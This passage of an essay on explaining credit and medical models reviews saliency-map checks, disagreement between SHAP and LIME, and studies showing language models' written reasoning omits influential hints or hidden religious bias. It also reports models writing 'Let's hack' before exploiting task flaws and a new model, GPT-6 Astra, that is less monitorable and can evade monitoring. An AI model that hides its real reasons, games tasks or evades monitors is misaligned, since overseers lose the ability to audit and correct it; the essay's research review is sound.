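If L is 1, δ is 5% and ε is 1%, five tries give her a 92% chance. For ten inputs varied together, she needs about 20,000 tries for a chance above 90%, which is still practical for a bank that can run its own model. The guarantee is limited, though, because she may not know L, and a decision tree's output can jump.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Explanations of image models are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised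 more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images, so a map that reflects learned patterns should look different from the one for a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. On a hospital scan, such a map might neatly outline an organ and persuade a doctor that the network had used the right part of the image.

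With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the map soon differed in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. A person judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

Later researchers qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the check when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, respond to scrambled weights.

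The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image model, finds that the maps change a good deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the model's weights, as any faithful map must, and still misrepresent what the network did with the pixels.

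Tabular data raises a related problem. Bordt and colleagues compared a model that was 96% accurate on breast-cancer records with the same type of model trained on random labels. The two models' SHAP shares were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both models correctly, but a doctor who saw only the shares couldn't have known which model was useless.

### Similar cases and rival methods

Two applicants with almost identical forms and scores would expect almost identical reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far explanations depart from this. They searched the area around each case for the largest value of

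change in the explanation ÷ change in the input

In one example, researchers altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed markedly. The researchers had searched for the worst alteration, so the example shows only that this can happen. Even random noise on pictures of handwritten digits, however, barely changed the predictions but changed the explanations considerably, and LIME's explanations sometimes changed dramatically. LIME and SHAP were both stable on a linear model and unstable on a small neural network.

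An explanation that changes between similar cases can still be faithful, because a network may reach nearly the same score by a different route. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola doubt that there is one right standard. A developer tracing a fault wants the explanation to include the model's quirks, while someone using the model to learn about borrowers wants only the stable patterns. For a bank writing refusal letters, unstable explanations are awkward whether or not they are faithful, because two neighbours with nearly the same finances could compare letters and find different reasons.

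Different methods can also disagree about the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

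Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement by comparing the inputs that each method ranked highest. If one method's top three are debt, income and age, and another's are debt, age and address, the lists share two inputs, but only debt has the same position in both. They applied six methods to eight models, using data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position.

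Agreement was sometimes higher, as in photographs, where LIME and Kernel SHAP shared about 95% of the regions they ranked highest. But high overlap can mean little when there are few inputs to choose from. The data on defendants had only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things, so two conflicting answers may both be accurate. But users don't know which answer they need. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

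*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when inputs carry much the same information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose a bank can train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on an applicant's total debt and the other on her monthly repayments. A faithful ranking puts debt first for one model and repayments first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete one can't leave the two inputs tied, so no ranking can meet all three requirements. The argument assumes only the Rashomon effect, which Rudin also relies on, and the paper reports that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it.

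*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes a fix called DASH, which uses a group of models (an ensemble). This could make the ranking more stable if a bank retrains its model every few months. But if only one of those models refused the applicant, a ranking based on the whole group may not describe what that model did.

### When the explainer has something to gain

Because many different explanations of a decision can be defended, it matters who chooses among them. Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer looking for a fault in her own model, the person choosing wants the most revealing explanation. The setting is adversarial when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant who might challenge it, and the bank has reason to prefer an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds to do so.

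Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can usually find an explanation that suits it. The bank chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data and the model itself. No agreed standard makes one combination correct, so an outsider can't easily object to any single choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. They also trained two kinds of model on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could assign the inputs different shares of the prediction for a patient on whom the models agreed. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanations can't serve their legal purpose of letting people contest decisions.

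People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among the methods' limitations. But the argument about choice applies even if everything the bank says is accurate.

The argument is most convincing for feature shares, where the loan model's two sets of figures are equally correct. A counterfactual is easier to check, because clearing the arrears either gets the applicant the loan or does not. But the bank can still choose which true statement to make, and might advise her to spend three more years at her address without ever mentioning the telephone field. Regulation B narrows this choice, but lenders can still work out the principal reasons in several ways.

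The two settings are also harder to separate in practice. A bank loses money when its model rejects good borrowers, so it shares some of the applicant's interest in finding errors. A company that sells diagnostic software to a hospital wants the sale, but it also wants the software to work well, which is why Bordt and colleagues class medical diagnosis as partly cooperative. Even inside a bank, a developer with a launch date may prefer a reassuring chart to a worrying one. Validators therefore have some reason to produce their own explanations instead of accepting the developer's.

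Bordt and colleagues suggest that an outside examiner ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by running it on data of the examiner's choosing and comparing refusal rates across groups. If society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, they see no solution except to ban black-box models and require readable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect explanations of readable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this.

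### Replies from the defenders

A supervisor could fix the comparison group in advance by requiring lenders to compare each refused applicant with people they accepted. In the loan model, accepted applicants have no arrears, though some have low income. Whatever share of them has low income, arrears get between 20 and 25 points and low income gets between 0 and 10, so arrears always rank first. The bank could no longer pick the group that suits it, and two banks' letters would be easier to compare.

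An explanation that follows the rule can still be poor advice. Suppose the bank starts accepting risks of up to 30%, and the supervisor asks it to compare refused applicants with those who only just passed. People with arrears alone now pass, at 25%. Compared with them, the applicant's arrears again get 0 points and her low income gets 15. That is a fair account of why she failed and they passed, but clearing her arrears would still get her the loan, so the bank should send a counterfactual with the explanation.

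Another reply is to use several methods together. The validator can then run the model herself where they disagree. Agreement is less informative, particularly between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which work in similar ways and may make the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but it doesn't show that the agreed explanation is faithful.

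The most convincing reply is that explanations can be useful without proving anything. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals to use alongside debugging and validation, and Bordt and colleagues accept that they are useful for finding faults. In guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, insurance supervisors similarly suggest that insurers could make the use of a complex system conditional on using tools such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising the tools' limitations.

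This use also answers part of the argument for testing the model directly, since an examiner has to know what to test. If SHAP ranks the blank telephone field highly, the validator knows to test it, and she loses only an afternoon if the lead is false. If the field doesn't appear in the ranking, she has learned much less, because SHAP may have credited some of its effect to a related input, such as the branch where the customer applied. She would still have to test the field before telling anyone that the model doesn't use it.

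## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it decided?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a bank that uses one may not need SHAP to get an explanation. For a loan application, the chain of thought might list the applicant's income, calculate that her debts take 45% of it, note two missed payments and recommend refusal. The text is in plain English, addresses the specific case and costs little to store, so to an auditor it looks like a careful loan officer's notes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimate that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning present it as a way to interpret models. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

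A model's written reasoning can mislead by leaving out something that changed the answer, such as an applicant's religion. It may also justify the answer with a method the model didn't use, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done differently. Barez and colleagues cite a case where a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the correct length is 13, then uses 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have given a different answer from the model's.

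### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test for omissions by adding a hint to the prompt and measuring its effect. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used four steps for each multiple-choice question:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, for example B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced the model.
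4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is then

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

In early tests, written reasoning did a poor job of showing how models decided. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in their prompts' example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two newer models, trained to reason at length, on questions that came with a hint about the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young adds that reasoning that left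 out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so auditors shouldn't take length as a sign of completeness.

Young's own figures are higher. He tested 12 models that anyone can download, and hints changed 10,276 of their answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% for individual models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the difference is not good evidence that models have improved. A second method of judging the same texts gave 82.6% overall and raised one model from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case it was accurate to leave the hint out of the reasoning.

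The models acknowledged some types of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5%. For a bank, the reverse would be better, because a note in the file that the branch manager likes an applicant resembles the professor's opinion much more than a stolen answer key.

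Young also searched the reasoning and the final replies for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A bank that stored only the replies would lose most of this evidence.

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have found similar problems without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but they still did it sometimes.

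### Loans, job applicants and patients

The most relevant experiment for lenders comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 2,500 artificial loan applications, and also tested decisions on job candidates and university applicants. A language model first suggested attributes that might affect the decisions, such as religion or a formal writing style. For each attribute, the researchers produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that respect, and compared the decisions:

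effect = (approved only in version 1 − approved only in version 2) ÷ number of applications

If the attribute makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. Where the counts clearly differed, the researchers checked the model's written reasoning for the changed decisions. They called the attribute an "unverbalized bias" if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of those cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its written reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model wrote that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem in one version and was outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by religion, but an auditor who read either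 explanation alone would have found a normal financial argument.

Five of the seven models favoured women by about two percentage points, and two favoured formally written applications by three or four. These effects are small, and some may come from unintended differences between the paired versions. The researchers had already discarded 42% of the candidate attributes for similar reasons. To check their method, they instructed one model to apply hidden biases and detected 85% of them. The models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

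*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that when language models evaluated job applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race and gender. The models inferred these characteristics from cues such as the applicant's college, and their written reasoning did not show the resulting bias. Editing the activation patterns that correlated with race and gender usually reduced the bias to below 1%. The activations therefore contained information that the written reasoning left out.

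The clinical evidence is harder to interpret. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts.

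A reason can be real even if deleting it does not change the decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with either arrears or very high debts, and an applicant has both. The bank would still refuse if either one were deleted, although both are good reasons for refusing. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that in such cases no single factor is necessary. Exam questions often contain several clues to the correct answer, which might explain part of the gap between correct and wrong answers. Chance could also explain some of it, because when a model's answer is uncertain, it will sometimes change no matter what the researchers delete. The deletions that changed the answer in the paper's worked example included DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that does not appear in the case as printed.

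The 23.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the stated reasons mattered, but the general approach of changing the input or the reasoning and seeing what happens is still sound. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer. A doctor who marks the reasoning against a checklist can't tell whether it caused the answer, so this kind of test is necessary.

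Asking a model what would have changed its decision is also unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models asked for the smallest change that would reverse their decision usually gave one that was too small. Such a model could tell a refused applicant to earn £2,000 more when she needs to earn £15,000 more. When asked for any change that would reverse the decision, models gave changes that worked but were much larger than necessary.

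### Is an incomplete account still useful?

Barez and colleagues count written reasoning as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything relevant that affected the answer. They expect written reasoning to fall short because a network does many things in parallel, while a text gives one step after another. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and also calculate the answer, so deleting either step from the text may not change the answer. They think the text helps people communicate with models but is not enough to explain a decision without further tests.

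Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint makes an account incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In the most favourable case, this changed about 60% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. They also had models write many accounts of the same case. With 16 attempts, one small model mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the question's metadata.

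The hint test measures only one kind of failure, but this doesn't help a bank much, because the bank has one stored account of each decision, not sixteen. The bank also has a legal reason to want a complete account. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the official commentary on Regulation B, under which a lender using a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal.

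Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, defend a different use of written reasoning, catching misbehaviour. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. An automated monitor that reads the text can flag such cases for a person to review, even if the text is an incomplete account of the model's reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues' main argument concerns tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out steps. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes it down and reads it back. Suppose a model has 50 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A calculation with 200 successive steps won't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down some of the intermediate results.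 They conclude that on hard enough tasks, the text is the model's working memory, and that people can normally understand it. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning but don't need to.

A model can probably accept or refuse a simple one-page loan application without writing out any steps first. Reconciling a year of statements from five accounts may be hard enough to require written steps, which would then probably show some of the reasoning the model actually used. The applicant's religion could still change the final decision without appearing in those steps.

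The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Korbak and colleagues say that written reasoning is incomplete, and that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety when a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning. They want to use the text as one warning system among several. Barez and colleagues mainly object to treating the text as an explanation, as a bank would if it copied it into a refusal letter.

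### GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues warned that new training methods or architectures could make written reasoning less informative. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI described the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" in the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

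OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

These tests show that written reasoning can become less informative from one model to the next, though they don't measure how well Astra would explain a loan refusal. A bank that has tested one version's logs should therefore test again after an update.

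Model architecture may become a bigger problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times before writing the next token. If Korbak and colleagues are right, such a model can take more reasoning steps without writing anything down. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

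### What a stored log can prove

Suppose a bank stores the full reasoning behind each recommendation, together with the records that the OCC framework encourages. If nobody has altered the log, an auditor can establish what the model wrote and compare it with the applicant's file. The reasoning may put the applicant's income at £20,000 when the payslips show £30,000, or rely on a lending rule the bank doesn't have. If it counts the applicant's religion against them, the auditor has found a serious problem. The auditor would still have to correct the text or the input and rerun the model to learn whether any of these problems changed the decision.

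A reader can conclude much less from what a log leaves out than from what it includes. Suppose religion decides 4% of a bank's cases, and the model's reasoning mentions it in 12.4% of those and in no others. If she reads 100 logs at random, about four will be from affected cases, and there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 will mention religion. Running the model on thousands of paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, is a much better way to find the bias.

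The bank needs similar tests before it uses the log to support a refusal letter. It can use the log to choose what to test first, changing each stated reason and rerunning the model several times to allow for chance. If either of two reasons might be enough for a refusal, it should change both together. It should also test factors that the log doesn't mention, starting with those the law forbids it to consider.

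An institution can also have the language model read the documents but not make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model turns the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal conditions, and a separate logic program determines whether the patient is eligible. The program's log accurately records how it decided and shows which conditions would have to change to reverse the result. The language model can still misread a document, but the mistake appears as a wrong entry that an auditor can check against the source. A bank could do the same with a readable credit model in place of the logic program, though it would lose any accuracy gained by letting the language model weigh the statements as a whole.

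## Does seeing the reasoning help people find errors?

Somebody still has to notice a wrong entry in VERDICT's log, a bad line in a points table, or an odd bar in a SHAP chart. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the reasoning, and the results are mostly disappointing. Advocates of readable models and of explained ones both assume that seeing it helps.

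### Apartment prices with the formula on show

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that was a simple weighted sum. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predictions. The predictions were almost always the same for both groups, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

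People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. Both groups would have made smaller errors by copying the model on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they could be worth in such a small home. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they encountered the model, and the difference disappeared.

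Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference for them. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse, as before.

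The participants were laypeople using a single model, so trained staff might do better. The researchers themselves could design the three-bathroom apartment because they saw from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula therefore helped the researchers look for weaknesses in the model, as a bank's validator does, but hindered participants pricing a single apartment, whose task was closer to a loan officer's.

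### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians know their subject and have more at stake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help from a model, they were right 73.0% of the time.

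The clinicians then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

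Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial can't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7-point recovery would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted signs the biased models were using that were irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To notice the problem, clinicians had to ask whether those signs were relevant. Clinicians who noticed it and ignored the model should have returned to about 73% accuracy, but those who saw the explanations averaged about 64%.

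Specialists have done slightly better with explanations in some other trials. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with a model's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, but 20 got worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

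Averages like these can rise even if no one catches the model's errors. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model 90%. If the explanations persuade her to accept every prediction, her accuracy rises to 90%. The biased cases in Jabbour's trial, where clinicians could improve their accuracy only by disagreeing with the model, are therefore more informative than the standard ones.

### The average effect across studies

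*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles, all using tasks in which people chose between fixed options. Across 7,706 participants, seeing a model's explanations along with its predictions improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with seeing the predictions alone. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of about 0.9 points.

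The gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag concludes that the true effect is probably even smaller than his average. He found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that use similar cases. Most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions, since people who saw predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help.

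A small average effect can hide harm in some settings. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, participants who saw incorrect explanations for correct advice picked up flawed ways of reasoning and did worse later, when they worked without the AI. A hospital that trains junior doctors with a tool that gives unfaithful explanations might therefore teach them mistakes that the model does not make.

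### Explanations as something to check

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes a reason why explanations so rarely help: an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. By "improves" they mean that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, a harder test than Haag's.

Their main example is a program that judges whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if the program highlights a route, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a route exists but not that none does, because a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one. It also doesn't work for every question. If the program had to choose the nearest of three exits, a route to one of them would not show that the other two were further away.

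Even a poor system can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a program that classifies images correctly only 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone. If she can always tell when the program is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

She ends up with 82%, better than her own 80%, with help from a program that is nearly always wrong.

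Unlike a route through a maze, most explanations in banking, medicine and criminal justice do not let people check the AI's answer. A feature attribution for a reoffending score may show that age and prior arrests affected the score most, but nobody can tell from this whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. In the five where it did, which included mazes and trivia questions, the person and the AI together always beat either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, predictions with confidence scores and no explanation had the same effect.

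Fok and Weld's account fits the results impressively well, but they decided which explanations counted as checkable, and they were classifying results that were already public. Mazes also differ from loan decisions in many ways besides checkability. Newer results, which are more mixed, are a better test of the account.

The two imaging trials fit the proposal reasonably well. A dermatologist can look at a mole and confirm that it has the feature named in an explanation. This is only a partial check, since a mole could have the feature and still be harmless, and the gain was small. The neurosurgeons' saliency maps marked where the model had found something but not what it had found, so the surgeons had little to check.

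Jabbour's trial is harder to fit with Fok and Weld's account. They accept that an explanation can also help by exposing an obvious flaw, for example when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. But the clinicians in the trial saw reasons that were not sensible and still did badly. So evidence of a flaw in the model's reasoning helps only if the person recognises it as a flaw.

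Other evidence suggests that the proposal is too narrow. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the credible interval included zero.

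People who get feedback might learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, even if they can't check any individual answer. Users of the invented system that highlights punctuation when it is wrong could learn that pattern, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. Berger and colleagues warn that their result is a correlation, because no study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Only 24 of the 370 results they analysed came from conditions with both feedback and explanations.

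If feedback does matter, explanations are hard to use in lending. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks, but a loan officer waits years for repayment data and gets none on the people she refused. She can still use an explanation to check some of the facts behind a score. If it lists a £20,000 debt as the main reason for a refusal, and the applicant has a letter showing that the debt was repaid last month, the loan officer has found a wrong input. She still can't tell from the explanation whether the model weighs debt correctly.

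Fok and Weld also claim that being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. A false account of how a program found a route is harmless if the route is good. The claim doesn't apply to loan refusal letters, which have to give the lender's real reasons. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases, and suggest that explanations may be more useful for auditing and debugging a model.

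### How faults in real systems came to light

No experiment shows how institutions find faults in models they already use, but some well-known cases do.

The first concerns an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' medical records at one large hospital. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for their need for care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

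Someone who read every weight in that algorithm might have found nothing wrong, because it predicted costs well. The mistake was choosing to predict costs. A validator could have questioned that choice after reading a one-line description of the algorithm, but would have needed the health records to show how much harm the choice did.

The Epic sepsis model warned staff at hundreds of American hospitals that a patient might be developing sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues checked its alerts against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model was a kind of weighted sum, but Epic kept the details secret. The health news site STAT later reported that one input was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A clinician with the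 formula could have seen that some alerts would come too late to be useful, but could not have seen from it that the model would miss two-thirds of cases.

Explanation methods played a larger part in a study of chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from two hospital systems to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same systems but 0.815 on images from a third. About 34% of the images from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could do well just by recognising where an image came from. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Heat maps suggested that the network was using the metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. The researchers could tell from the drop in performance that there was a problem, and the maps helped them identify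 the cause.

The Apple Card inquiry began after a software developer wrote on Twitter in November 2019 that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that it did not consider sex. That did not rule out discrimination, since other inputs can stand in for sex. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination and that men and women with similar credit records had received similar results. But it criticised the bank's customer service and its lack of transparency, which had left customers to guess at the reasons for its decisions.

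The Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt calculated debts by spreading yearly income evenly across fortnights. Anyone could understand the rule, and government lawyers warned in 2014 that using it to establish debts might be unlawful. The government introduced the scheme anyway. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and it later agreed to repay more than A$700 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. The lawyers had understood the rule, but they lacked the standing that bank supervisors consider part of effective challenge.

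| System | Fault | How it came to light | Could reading the model have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management algorithm | Cost stood in for medical need | Comparing scores with health records | Not from the weights, but a description of its target gave a strong hint |
| Epic sepsis model | Missed most cases of sepsis | Comparing alerts with later diagnoses | Only in part, through the antibiotics input |
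| Chest X-ray network | Used signs of where the image came from | Testing at another hospital, then heat maps | Heat maps helped to find the cause |
| Apple Card | Alleged sex discrimination, which the regulator did not find | A customer's complaint, then analysis of applications | No, because other inputs can stand in for sex |
| Robodebt | Unlawful calculation of debts | Legal advice, then court cases | Yes, and lawyers saw the problem before launch |

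In these cases, people found the errors mainly through comparisons with outcomes and records. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a clearer example of finding an error by reading the model's reasoning, and researchers caught the error before any hospital relied on the model.

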